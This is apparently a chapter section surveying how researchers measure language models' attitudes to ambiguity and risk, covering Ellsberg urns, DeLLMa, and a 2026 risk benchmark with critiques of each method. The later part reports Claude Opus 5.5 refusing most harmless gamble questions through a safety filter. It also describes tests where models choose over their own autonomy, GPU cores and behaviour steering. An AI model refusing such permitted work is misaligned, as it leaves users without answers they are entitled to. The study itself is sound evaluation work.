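A model trained to a chosen level of caution still needs probabilities to apply that caution. The tests described so far supplied them as numbers, as words like "likely" or as a record of past outcomes, but many real decisions come with none of these. Researchers mostly study this kind of ambiguity with Ellsberg's pair of urns.

### Ellsberg's two urns

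Two urns each contain 100 balls, all red or black. The first urn has 50 of each colour, but the player doesn't know the mix in the second. The player bets on a colour, chooses an urn, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from it is that colour. Many people choose the first urn both when they bet on red and when they bet on black.

Eichberger and Pirner (2018), in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space*, show why these two choices conflict. Let p be the probability that the player gives to drawing red from the second urn. If the player prefers the first urn for the bet on red, then

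½·u(100) + ½·u(0) > p·u(100) + (1 − p)·u(0)

which simplifies to p < ½. The same comparison for black gives 1 − p < ½, or p > ½. The player would have to think that both colours have a chance below one half, although the two chances must add up to one. Dislike of risk can't explain this, because both urns offer the same two payoffs. The argument only assumes that $100 is better than nothing.

The choices fit a single ranking, with both bets on the known urn above both bets on the unknown one, so they are coherent in the sense used for budgets. But they violate subjective expected utility, a stricter standard under which a chooser has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

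A common explanation is that people consider several mixes possible and judge each bet by its worst case. Someone who thinks the share of red could be anywhere from 40% to 60% treats a bet on either colour as a 40% chance, which is worse than a known 50% chance. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With a weight of 0.6 on the worst case, the bet counts as a 48% chance. Economists disagree about whether this ambiguity aversion is a mistake. Helzner notes that Ellsberg defended it as reasonable.

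Not everyone is ambiguity averse. Eichberger and Pirner cite Oechssler and Roomets's review of 39 experiments, in which the median share of ambiguity-averse people was 59%, with wide variation between studies. *Ever since Ellsberg* analyses an experiment in which 154 people divided a budget among three assets. One asset had a known one-third chance of paying, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown split. People could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of those two. Their choices were about as consistent with expected utility as those in a matching experiment with known odds. A weight of one half on the worst case means no ambiguity aversion, and the best-fitting weight was typically just above that. A model with ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 43% of the people, and a model with fixed, equal probabilities better explained those of 45%.

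### The urns as a test for language models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave a version of this choice to open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They tested some of the models both with and without reasoning. In their sample prompt, the known urn has 25 red and 25 black balls, and the unknown urn has 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Both urns pay $30 for a red ball and nothing for a black one. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options, and recorded how often a model picked the known urn.

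Most of the models picked the option with known probabilities nearly every time. Tak and colleagues conclude that the models' ambiguity aversion is far stronger than people's. The version of Olmo 3 without reasoning mostly chose according to the order of the options, which made it look neutral at first.

However, the task pays only on red. A model that expects 20 red balls among the 50 in the unknown urn would maximise expected utility by choosing the known one. Only a bet on black would distinguish it from an ambiguity-averse model, which would stay with the known urn while the first model switched to the unknown one. A suspicious player could reasonably expect few red balls, thinking that whoever filled the urn left out the winning colour. Without that second bet, the near-ceiling preference for the known urn is compatible with ambiguity aversion but doesn't establish it.

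Asking about both colours would still leave the problem of ties. A model that gives red a probability of exactly 50% is indifferent between the urns, so a slight tendency toward one answer can determine its choice, as when GPT-5-nano declined every stock with an expected return of zero. Tak and colleagues also had the models always write the most probable next word, which turns a slight tendency into the same choice almost every time. A slightly larger prize for the unknown urn would help, for example $31 compared with $30 for the known one. An indifferent model would then choose the unknown urn, while a clearly ambiguity-averse one would keep choosing the known urn for both colours.

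The comparison "nearly 100% versus 59%" also overstates the gap between models and people, because 59% is a share of people rather than of choices. If the other 41% picked an urn at random, people overall would choose the known urn in about 80% of single questions.

#### Inducing sadness

Tak and colleagues then tested whether sadness changes the choice, because earlier research had found that it makes people less ambiguity averse. They induced sadness either with a prompt that told the model to pretend to feel sad or by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To change the activations, they found a direction in them that separates emotional from neutral texts and added a vector in that direction while the model was answering.

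In Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the prompt slightly increased the preference for the known urn, while the vector reduced it, especially when the prize was large. The vector had the same effect in the reasoning version of Olmo 3. The results for Qwen3-8B were erratic. Tak and colleagues consider the vector's effect more human-like because it goes in the same direction as the effect in people.

But a preference near 100% has almost no room to rise, and a model that picks urns at random looks the same as one that is neutral about ambiguity. The vectors may therefore have just disrupted the models. In the same study, models tended to violate the axioms of rational choice more often when the steering was stronger, and in one published example, Qwen3-8B's output under a fear vector showed repeated confusion about what the question was. Steering with a random vector of the same strength would be a useful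 control.

### One number for sensitivity

Helzner measures how closely a model's choices follow subjective expected utility overall, rather than looking for one particular violation. He applies the softmax rule to expected utilities on a scale from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best. A sensitivity parameter α multiplies the differences in expected utility, as β did in Ge and colleagues' fits, so a chooser with a higher α picks the better option more reliably. (This α is unrelated to the one in Prelec's formula.) For example, if two options have expected utilities of 0.60 and 0.50 and α is 20, the odds in favour of the better one are e^(20 × 0.10), or about 7.4 to 1, so the chooser picks it 88% of the time. With an α of 60, it does so 99.8% of the time.

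Doubling every utility and halving α would give the same predictions, so Helzner fixes the utility scale from 0 to 1. This makes values of α comparable within one set of questions, but not between sets with different consequences.

#### Beliefs and utilities trade off

The choices reveal much less about the beliefs and utilities behind them. Suppose an option can lead to the worst consequence or to a middling one. A chooser who gives the middling one a probability of 80% and a utility of 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.4 for the option, and so does a chooser who gives it a probability of 50% and a utility of 0.8. Both make the same choices about this option, although their beliefs and utilities differ. Over many different options, their choices would differ somewhat, but the differences can be too small to detect with a realistic number of choices.

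Helzner tested the fitting method by simulating choosers with known parameters and fitting the formula to their choices. The 90% intervals for α contained the true value in 45 of 50 runs, which is the expected number. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide.

The chooser's beliefs play no part in lotteries with stated odds, and Helzner proves that enough varied lotteries of this kind would identify the utilities. But when he replaced half of 50 simulated choices with lotteries, the intervals for the utilities narrowed by only about 0.8%. By contrast, doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%. A proof that data could in principle determine a parameter is therefore little evidence that an experiment of practical size will do so.

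#### Claims and urns

Helzner then tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both much less capable than current models. In one task, the options were insurance claims, and the consequence was how many of two investigators agreed that the claim warranted investigation. In the other, the options were urn gambles that paid $0 to $3, some with known odds and others with moderate or high ambiguity.

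The model wrote a short assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose from menus of two to four. Software turned each assessment into 32 numbers, which the formula used to estimate the beliefs. At each of five temperatures, a model made 300 choices, covering 100 problems in three different orders. The experiment tested whether α falls as the temperature rises.

| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
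|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

For GPT-4o, the data support a decline in α in both tasks. On the urns, α fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. If one of two gambles is better by 0.02 in expected utility, the model would pick it 74% of the time at the higher temperature, instead of 90%. Raising the temperature adds randomness, which should make choices less sensitive to expected utility, so the result is mainly a check that the method works.

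The two Claude results are inconclusive, so they don't rule out an effect of temperature. Helzner calculated that in the insurance task he could have reliably detected only a decline in α of about 36 or more per unit of temperature. A decline as large as GPT-4o's would have gone unnoticed. The evidence that the models differ is also modest. In the insurance task, the probability that GPT-4o's α declines more steeply than Claude's is 82%.

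Sensitivity differs from repeatability. At temperature 0, a model gives almost the same answer every time, but the estimates of α were still finite. This is partly because of the range of values that Helzner assumed to be plausible before seeing the data. But α also drops if a model's choices depend on the order of the menu, or on anything else that the fitted beliefs and utilities leave out. Because α describes the whole procedure, including the written assessments and their conversion to numbers, a low value wouldn't show which step caused it.

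#### Why the urns don't reveal ambiguity aversion here

Although half of the experiment uses Ellsberg-style urns, it can't test for ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg's contradiction depends on the chances of red and black in one urn adding up to one. Helzner's formula gives each gamble its own probabilities for the payouts. Because it has 32 numbers to describe each of only 30 gambles, it can fit almost any pattern of beliefs. For example, it could give a bet on red and a bet on black from the same urn a 40% chance of winning each. An ambiguity-averse model would then look like a reliable maximiser with pessimistic beliefs, and its α could be high.

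If the estimated beliefs can't account for the pattern, α falls instead, and the model looks erratic. Either way, the estimates can't separate ambiguity aversion from distorted beliefs or randomness. Helzner says a proper test would need a formula with its own parameter for ambiguity, such as the weight on the worst case. It would also need to analyse the known and ambiguous gambles separately, whereas his estimates pool them.

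### Judging decisions by how they turn out

Helzner's method ignores what happened after a choice. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, do the opposite and score models against real outcomes. DeLLMa is a procedure that leads a model through an expected-utility calculation:

1. The model lists unknown factors that matter for the user's goal, such as the weather or demand, and a few possible values for each.
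2. It labels each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the labels to probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
3. The program draws scenarios from these probabilities and combines each one with every available action. The model ranks the combinations in batches, and a statistical model turns the rankings into utilities.
4. The program averages the utilities of each action over the scenarios and picks the action with the highest average.

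For example, suppose the probability of drought is 30%, according to a farmer's forecast. Avocados have a utility of 0.9 in a normal year and 0.2 in a drought, and grapes have 0.7 and 0.6. The expected utility is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 for avocados and 0.67 for grapes, so the procedure picks avocados.

The researchers tested DeLLMa on choices of crops and stocks. In the crop problems, the model read a US government report from September 2021 and chose which fruit to plant in California. The best choice was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In the stock problems, the model received 24 months of prices and chose which stock to buy on December 1, 2023 and sell on December 29. Each set has 120 problems, one for every combination of two or more of its seven options. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the model picked the option that turned out best.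 Normalised utility gives partial credit, so if the chosen fruit brings in $8,000 and the best one $10,000, the score is 0.8.

DeLLMa's best accuracy was 73.3% on crops and 64.2% on stocks. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly, barely better than the average of about 30% expected from random guessing.

#### A good decision can turn out badly

Avocados were the better choice given the farmer's information. But if the drought comes, an answer of avocados is marked wrong, and an answer of grapes gets full marks even if it was picked by tossing a coin. Partial credit reduces the penalty, but the score still depends on the weather.

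DeLLMa's answer keys come from one farming year and one month of stock returns, so luck does not average out as it largely would over many independent decisions. The fruit with the highest revenue is the right answer in all 63 problems that include it, and the fruit with the second-highest revenue is right in another 31. Anyone who identified those two would score at least 78%, more than DeLLMa did. The same arithmetic applies to the stocks. The 120 problems in each set are therefore far from 120 independent tests, and DeLLMa's large lead is weaker evidence of better decisions than it appears. For the crop problems, the answers may also have been in the model's training data, because the outcomes are from 2022 and the version of GPT-4 used came out in late 2023.

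Helzner accepts outcomes as a measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Coherence tests can't reveal wrong beliefs. A farmer who is certain of a drought every year could pass these tests, but a long record of harvests would show that the belief is wrong.

DeLLMa's separate steps let researchers check the forecasts and rankings more directly, without relying on the harvest to show whether the choice was good. Liu and colleagues compared the crop forecasts with what happened. The forecast probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 6 percentage points for GPT-4 and 14 for Claude 3. They also ranked pairs of outcomes themselves, agreeing with GPT-4 on 70% of the pairs and with each other on 78%.

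In another check, they kept the list of factors but replaced the models' forecasts with equal probabilities for every value. Claude 3's accuracy on the crop problems fell from 40.8% to 32.5%, but GPT-4's fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems out of 120.

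## The 2026 risk benchmark

In the DeLLMa problems, a model had to forecast the weather or the market before it could choose well. A benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities published in November 2026, removes the need to forecast. In each question, the model chooses between a sure amount and a coin flip with two stated payoffs. The researchers vary almost everything else: the wording, the size of the stakes, who gets the payoff, and whether it comes in tokens, dollars, years of life or tonnes of grain. The benchmark therefore mostly tests invariance and carry-over. The nine main models tested include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

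### A ladder of sure amounts

The basic gamble is again a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The model compares it with eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, and answers each question 50 times. Each prompt contains only one question, with no sign that it belongs to a list, and the gamble comes first in half of the prompts. Unlike the 2024 price lists, this design allows inconsistent choices, such as taking a sure 8 tokens but refusing a sure 9.

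The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of sure choices at each amount x:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x)))

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the model takes 50% of the time, which is −b₀/b₁. For example, if b₀ = −16 and b₁ = 2, a model takes a sure 7 tokens 12% of the time, a sure 8 tokens 50% of the time and a sure 9 tokens 88% of the time, so its certainty equivalent is 8 tokens.

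Many current models switch abruptly instead. They always gamble when the sure amount is 9 and never when it is 10. The fitted certainty equivalent is then 9.5, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, because no question falls between the two amounts. This counts as risk neutral. At 10 tokens the options have the same expected value, so a model that always takes the option with the higher expected value and breaks ties in favour of the sure amount will switch at 10. A model that breaks ties in favour of the gamble gets 10.5 and is just as neutral. Any movement between 9.5 and 10.5 may therefore reflect only how a model breaks ties.

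### Rewording the coin flip

Mikaelson and colleagues measure repeatability by estimating how much the certainty equivalent would vary if it were based on single answers. They measure invariance by taking the largest gap between the certainty equivalents from different versions of the prompt. Both figures are in tokens, and a larger figure means a less stable model.

Some versions change the order of the options, the answer format (free text, multiple choice or structured data), whether the options appear together or separately, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Others present the same information in a different form, using five ways of stating the odds, five layouts, five selections of introductory sentences and nineteen tones. The tones include legal language, sports commentary and archaic English ("Behold, a choice is set before thee").

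Another set contains the original prompt and 30 versions that each add a sentence or short paragraph to it. Some add the claim that most people choose the certain amount, that a poker group will see the answer, or that tokens convert to compute credits. Others add only a distraction, such as a statement that it is Tuesday or a short paragraph about igneous rocks.

Some of these changes give a model good reason to choose differently. The day of the week is irrelevant, but a sentence that makes the tokens useless removes the reason to care about them, and one that sets the goal of maximising tokens nearly determines the answer. A shift after either of these sentences is weak evidence against a model. The measure also depends on how many versions the researchers try, since the largest gap among 31 prompts tends to exceed the gap between two. For the rewordings, they also report the gap among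 the steadiest 80% of versions, which reduces this problem.

The early models' answers changed with the order of the options and the exact phrasing. Newer models are much more consistent. The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 were almost perfectly stable when questions were repeated or reworded, and GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was within 0.01 tokens of the risk-neutral value.

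### From 10 dollars to 10 million

Stability with tokens didn't carry over to large sums of money. In the stakes experiment, the gamble pays either half or one and a half times its expected value, which rises from $10 to $10 million. The model compares each gamble with 41 sure amounts. The table gives approximate risk premiums, and its last column gives the sure amount each model values as much as a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million.

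| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −10% | −24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5% | −15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5% | −15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | −8% | $9.2 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | $9.6 to $10.4 million |
| Qwen3 8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | $9.6 to $10.4 million |

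No fixed payoff exponent fits the frontier models' choices. For Opus 5 and Gemini, the exponent would have to fall from about 0.6, close to the human average, to about −0.1. For Sonnet 5, it would have to fall from about 0.25 to −0.9. Faulty arithmetic probably doesn't explain this, because the prompt includes the gamble's expected value.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the four frontier models may be copying a human pattern from their training data, or that alignment training makes them more cautious when more is at stake. The match with human behavior is inexact, because higher stakes made Holt and Laury's subjects more cautious mainly when the payoffs were real, and the models' payoffs were hypothetical. However, Holt and Laury multiplied the stakes by only 20, compared with a million in the benchmark.

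Greater caution with millions may be sensible, since most people would gain less from a second $5 million than from the first, but it makes small trials misleading. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a risk-neutral hedge fund manager who tests a model with a small sum, then gives it the whole portfolio and finds that it has become too cautious. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in poker. Most models played more cautiously as the compulsory bets rose, though Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed.

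### Choosing for itself, a person or another AI

The next experiment reuses the 20-token gamble but varies who receives the tokens. The model chooses for itself, for a human or for another AI. When it chooses for others, it has to estimate what they would want. These are the certainty equivalents in tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
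| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

Mikaelson and colleagues count the first five models in the table as distinguishing between recipients. Llama is a doubtful case because all three of its values lie between 9.5 and 10.5. It might always take the better option and differ between recipients only in how it settles the tie at 10 tokens. The other four accept fewer tokens on average to avoid risk when they choose for a person. Opus 5, for instance, sometimes takes a sure 8 or 9 tokens for a human over a gamble worth 10 on average.

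This is a virtue only if it predicts the person's preferences well. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the same gamble is worth about 7.5 tokens, so Kimi K3 and Opus 5 come fairly close to a typical human answer. The models that answer 9.5 for everyone follow expected value, which would suit a risk-neutral user but not the average one, even though the prompt asks them to consider somebody else's preferences.

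#### When tokens have consequences

The researchers then gave the tokens a use. More tokens give an AI recipient either more GPU cores (processors that help it complete future tasks) or stronger steering of its future responses towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a human recipient, each token is worth $10.

These consequences mostly made the models more cautious. Of the 42 comparisons that passed the quality checks, 20 showed a statistically reliable change, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6's choices didn't change. Most of the shifts were smaller than one token, the distance between neighbouring rungs. Steering produced the only larger reliable shifts, lowering Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.06 tokens when it chose for itself and by 1.18 when it chose for another AI.

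Opus 5, DeepSeek, Llama and Kimi all responded more to steering than to GPU cores in at least one comparison, and no model reliably did the opposite. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this is because steering changes the model's behaviour directly, while GPU cores are only a resource. But the prompt doesn't specify how much steering each token provides, or whether the tenth token adds as much as the first. A model might reasonably choose some guaranteed steering over an even chance of none if the first few tokens are likely to matter most.

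When a person's tokens were worth money, Gemini became more cautious by 0.67 tokens and Kimi less cautious by 0.39. Opus 5 hardly changed, perhaps because it was already careful with a person's tokens. The effects of the recipient and the consequence are roughly additive. For example, Gemini's certainty equivalent falls by 0.39 tokens when the recipient is a person instead of itself and by another 0.67 when the tokens become money, for a total of 1.06.

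### Realistic scenarios

Thirteen scenarios put the coin flip into a story. Six concern people, such as patients, schoolchildren or subway passengers. Seven concern the AI system's own situation, such as its processing speed, its user ratings or how much it may decide without human review. In one scenario, an agricultural adviser in a drought chooses between a crop with a guaranteed yield and another that will produce either 1 or 7 tonnes per hectare.

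Most models stay close to expected value in nearly all scenarios. Claude Opus 5 is strongly risk averse, with a premium below −20%, in six of them. (The paper's text gives the count as six of fourteen, but its list has thirteen scenarios.) GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are strongly risk averse in only one, about a pension fund.

The −20% line treats the scenarios unequally. In the education scenario, average test scores either rise to 82 or fall to 58, so the expected score is 70. A model that refused the gamble even for a guaranteed 58 would have a premium of only −17% and would count as mildly averse at most. In the pension scenario, the outcomes are a 12% or a 2% annual return, and the premium can reach −71%. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore recommend only rough conclusions from these percentages and use another scale for comparisons:

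scaled certainty equivalent = (certainty equivalent − worse payoff) / (better payoff − worse payoff)

On this scale, 0.5 is risk neutral in every scenario. A certainty equivalent of 8 for the 20-token gamble becomes 0.4, as does a guaranteed score of 67.6 in the education scenario.

#### The pension fund

In one scenario, a manager of teachers' retirement savings must choose between a guaranteed annual return for ten years and a fund that will return either 12% or 2% a year. The benchmark treats 7%, the average of the two, as the neutral point. In published answers, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6% over the fund, and GPT-5.6 chose a guaranteed 5.5%. Both answers cited the danger of a poor decade for people who depend on the money.

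The average return is a questionable reference point because returns compound. Over ten years, $1 grows to $3.11 at 12% and $1.22 at 2%. The average, $2.16, is what a guaranteed 8.0% a year would produce. Someone who maximises expected final wealth should therefore refuse a guaranteed 7.5%, and the benchmark would classify them as risk seeking. With logarithmic utility, which many economists would call quite cautious, the certainty equivalent is 6.9%, which would look nearly neutral on the benchmark. The models that accepted 5.5% or 6% were therefore even more cautious than their scores suggest.

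Their answers were also less consistent than with tokens. In two published responses, Opus 5 chose differently when offered the same guaranteed 5%. It took the guarantee in one, arguing that a bad decade could force benefit cuts, and the risky fund in the other, arguing that 5% would also fall short of what the pension scheme needs. Both arguments are reasonable, and the prompt has too little information about the scheme's obligations to decide between them.

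#### Autonomy

Opus 5 was most risk-averse in a scenario about its own freedom to act. It chose between two governance frameworks that set how many of every 100 decisions it could make without human review. One guaranteed a fixed number. The other allowed 80 if it worked well but only 10 if errors in the framework triggered a safety review, for an average of 45. Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14 to this gamble. It wrote that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake, that oversight catches mistakes it can't detect, and that a framework that may contain errors is a bad one even if the gamble turns out well. Gemini and GPT-5.6 calculated the average and chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34.

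"Attitude to risk" is a loose description of the difference. The score measures risk aversion only if more autonomy is better, and Opus 5 rejected that premise in its answer. Someone who doesn't want something can refuse a gamble over how much of it they get without being averse to risk.

### Refusals by Opus 5.5

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 but left it out of the comparison because it refused so many questions. It refused every choice about tokens for itself, even when they had no consequences, and 69% of those for a human. In the scenarios, it refused 70% of the questions about AI systems and 33% of those about people. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each received roughly 18,000 questions and answered all of them.

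The researchers rightly didn't score refusals as choices of the sure amount. Doing so would have made Opus 5.5 look extremely risk averse. Fitting a curve to the remaining answers could also have been misleading, because the refusals were far from random. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. This suggests that the wording triggered the refusals, not the decision itself. The researchers couldn't investigate further because the refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reason.

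### Numbers without a story

A low score in a scenario can come from the setting or from the size of the numbers. To separate the two, Mikaelson and colleagues ran an "anchor study" that uses bare coin flips for dollars. Its sixteen gambles combine four expected values ($4, $20, $100 and $200) with four spreads, in which the payoffs lie 15%, 40%, 70% or 100% above and below the expected value. A regression on the results predicts the model's scaled certainty equivalent for any bare gamble of similar size and spread. The effect of a setting is the observed value minus this prediction.

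The last column of the next table summarises that effect over 21 settings (the thirteen scenarios and eight versions of the token gamble). The other columns give the scaled certainty equivalents at two corners of the grid. Qwen3 8B has no row because its answers were too erratic for a prediction.

| Model | $4, narrowest spread | $200, widest spread | Effect of the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.479 | 0.475 | more cautious with the pension fund |
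| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.479 | 0.475 | more cautious with the pension fund |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.452 | 0.462 | more cautious with the pension fund |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.478 | 0.431 | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.435 | 0.413 | more cautious in nine scenarios |
| Kimi K3 | 0.386 | 0.342 | varies by scenario |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.396 | 0.308 | bolder in fifteen settings |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.334 | 0.162 | closer to neutral with tokens and in AI scenarios |

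Mikaelson and colleagues describe the first five models as mildly risk averse. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini, this probably reflects only how they handle a tie between the gamble and a sure amount equal to its expected value, since both switch at the first sure amount below that value. GLM-5.2, by contrast, is strongly risk averse. It values a coin flip between $400 and nothing at about $65, although the average payoff is $200.

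Opus 5 deviates from the prediction mostly because of the story. Its scaled value in the autonomy scenario is 0.44 below the prediction, which puts its certainty equivalent close to the worst outcome. The next largest effect, −0.31, is in a scenario about how many users it serves. Its choices in the eight token settings are all within 0.04 of the prediction.

Llama's results show how much an estimate can depend on the prompt. In the stakes experiment, Llama stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at stakes up to $10 million. But its choices between bare gambles imply a premium of roughly −16% for a gamble with the same relative spread and an expected value of $200. The stakes prompt states the expected value, which may explain the difference. In its written reasoning about the bare gambles, Llama treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and assumed a default that changed with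 the stakes.

#### A profile in three parts

The researchers summarize these results in a profile for people choosing a model. *Level* is the average scaled certainty equivalent over the 21 settings. *Domain sensitivity* is how much the setting changes the model's attitude to risk. *Transition* is how abruptly the model switches from always gambling to always taking the sure amount. A sharp transition happens within one rung. In a gradual transition, the model mixes the two choices over several rungs, as people usually do. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek switched gradually in several settings, and the other models rarely or never did.

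A sharp transition makes a model easier to predict. A gradual one might suit an agent that should act like its user, but the researchers don't test this. A model whose choices vary at random doesn't necessarily choose as any person would.

The paper defines domain sensitivity in two ways. In the main text, it is how far a model departs from the bare-gamble prediction, and Opus 5 is the most sensitive of the leading models. In the appendix, it is the share of clearly non-neutral settings in which a model's attitude is the opposite of its usual one. Every model scores zero on this second measure. Opus 5 does so because it is never risk seeking, and a buyer who saw only that score would wrongly conclude that it treats all subjects alike.

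The profile also leaves out settings in which a model's choices were inconsistent, for example when it chose the sure option clearly less often after the sure amount was raised. This is sensible for estimating a switching point, but it means the three scores describe a model only in settings where its choices were consistent. Qwen's level is based on only six of the 21 settings.

#### Does the ranking carry over?

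Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, report more consistent behaviour. They had six models steer a drone, assign priorities to patients and divide up an investment portfolio. In each task, the model first rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose an action on a scale from cautious to bold. The rating helps show whether a model chose a bold action because it rated the danger as low or despite rating it as high. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

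The perfect agreement depends on leaving out Grok 4 after seeing its results. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the other tasks is 0.33, which is not statistically significant with six models. The ranking could also stay the same while each model's caution changed a lot, as long as the models changed together. In the Rethink Priorities benchmark, even the ranking changes, with GLM-5.2 the most cautious model on bare gambles and Opus 5 the most cautious over the whole set.

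### Why newer models are steadier

Newer models are steadier and closer to risk neutral, and Mikaelson and colleagues think the second change causes the first. Expected value doesn't depend on the wording of the question. A model that calculates it and picks the option with the higher value will therefore give the same answer when asked again, ignore the order of the options and make the same choices about wheat as about tokens, even if it has no lasting attitude to risk.

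Part of the evidence comes from comparing prompts. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when both options appeared together rather than separately, and when they could reason before answering. Both conditions make expected values easier to compare. Other studies of reasoning models found similar results. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models' choices stayed near expected value regardless of the order of the options.

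In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, 28 models named the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 gave a finite bid, and the median bid was $10, much like a person's. When the game was limited to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21, 26 of the 28 models followed the expected value.

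Many models thus offered more for the shortened game than for the original, although the shortened game never pays more and sometimes pays much less. No consistent attitude to risk can explain this. A model would behave this way if it calculated whenever the calculation gave a usable number and otherwise gave a plausible human answer.

#### Older models could calculate too

One version of the explanation is that older models were worse at arithmetic. To check this, Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families, including GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5. The settings shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of the 21 cases, Sonnet 4's in 11 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. Their successors' choices shifted in at most one case each. GPT-4o was also extremely cautious, with an average scaled value of 0.17, equivalent to 3.4 tokens for the 20-token gamble.

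Two other language models then classified the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value, without seeing which model had written each answer. In at least 93% of these cases, most of the older models had calculated the expected value, rarely with errors, but chose the lower-value option anyway, usually because of something in the story. Newer models ignored the story more often. The share of expected-value choices made without any reference to it rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

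Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that models have become more inclined to act on expected value, rather than learning to compute it. This explanation fits OpenAI's models less well than most other families. GPT-4o stated an expected value in only 54% of its answers, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6, so a greater readiness to calculate probably contributed to the change. The trend also isn't universal, since GLM-5.2 departs from expected value more often than its predecessor. Across the seven families, the settings shifted 65 of 131 usable results for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones, and nearly all of those 43 came from Llama, Kimi and GLM.

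Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. The effects of presentation and of the shortened St. Petersburg game don't have this weakness, because they appear in the choices themselves.

#### Stable but far from expected value

If models' choices were steady only because they maximise expected value, those choices should be unsteady in scenarios where the models are risk averse. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this prediction in such scenarios and found that the scenarios fell into two kinds.

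In some scenarios, the bad outcome is just a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Rewording these scenarios moved the scaled certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24. In others, the bad outcome crosses a threshold with a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. The models' answers were just as far from expected value in these scenarios, but rewording moved them by only 0.01 to 0.06.

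The researchers therefore revise their explanation. A model chooses consistently when the scenario leads it to apply one rule, whether that is "take the higher average" or "never let the bridge close". When the prompt leaves open whether to maximise a number or be careful with it, the model picks between the two each time, and small changes in wording can change which it picks.

This is plausible but tentative, because it rests on only three purpose-built cases of each kind. In some of the unsteady scenarios, such as the one about agricultural policy, most of the shift in choices came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity in question. The scenario had left open whether to do that, so the model's choices should change when the instruction is added. The threshold cases may also involve no risk aversion in the strict sense. If a closed bridge is a disaster, avoiding it can maximise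 expected utility even though it doesn't maximise expected traffic.

### What a coin flip can't measure

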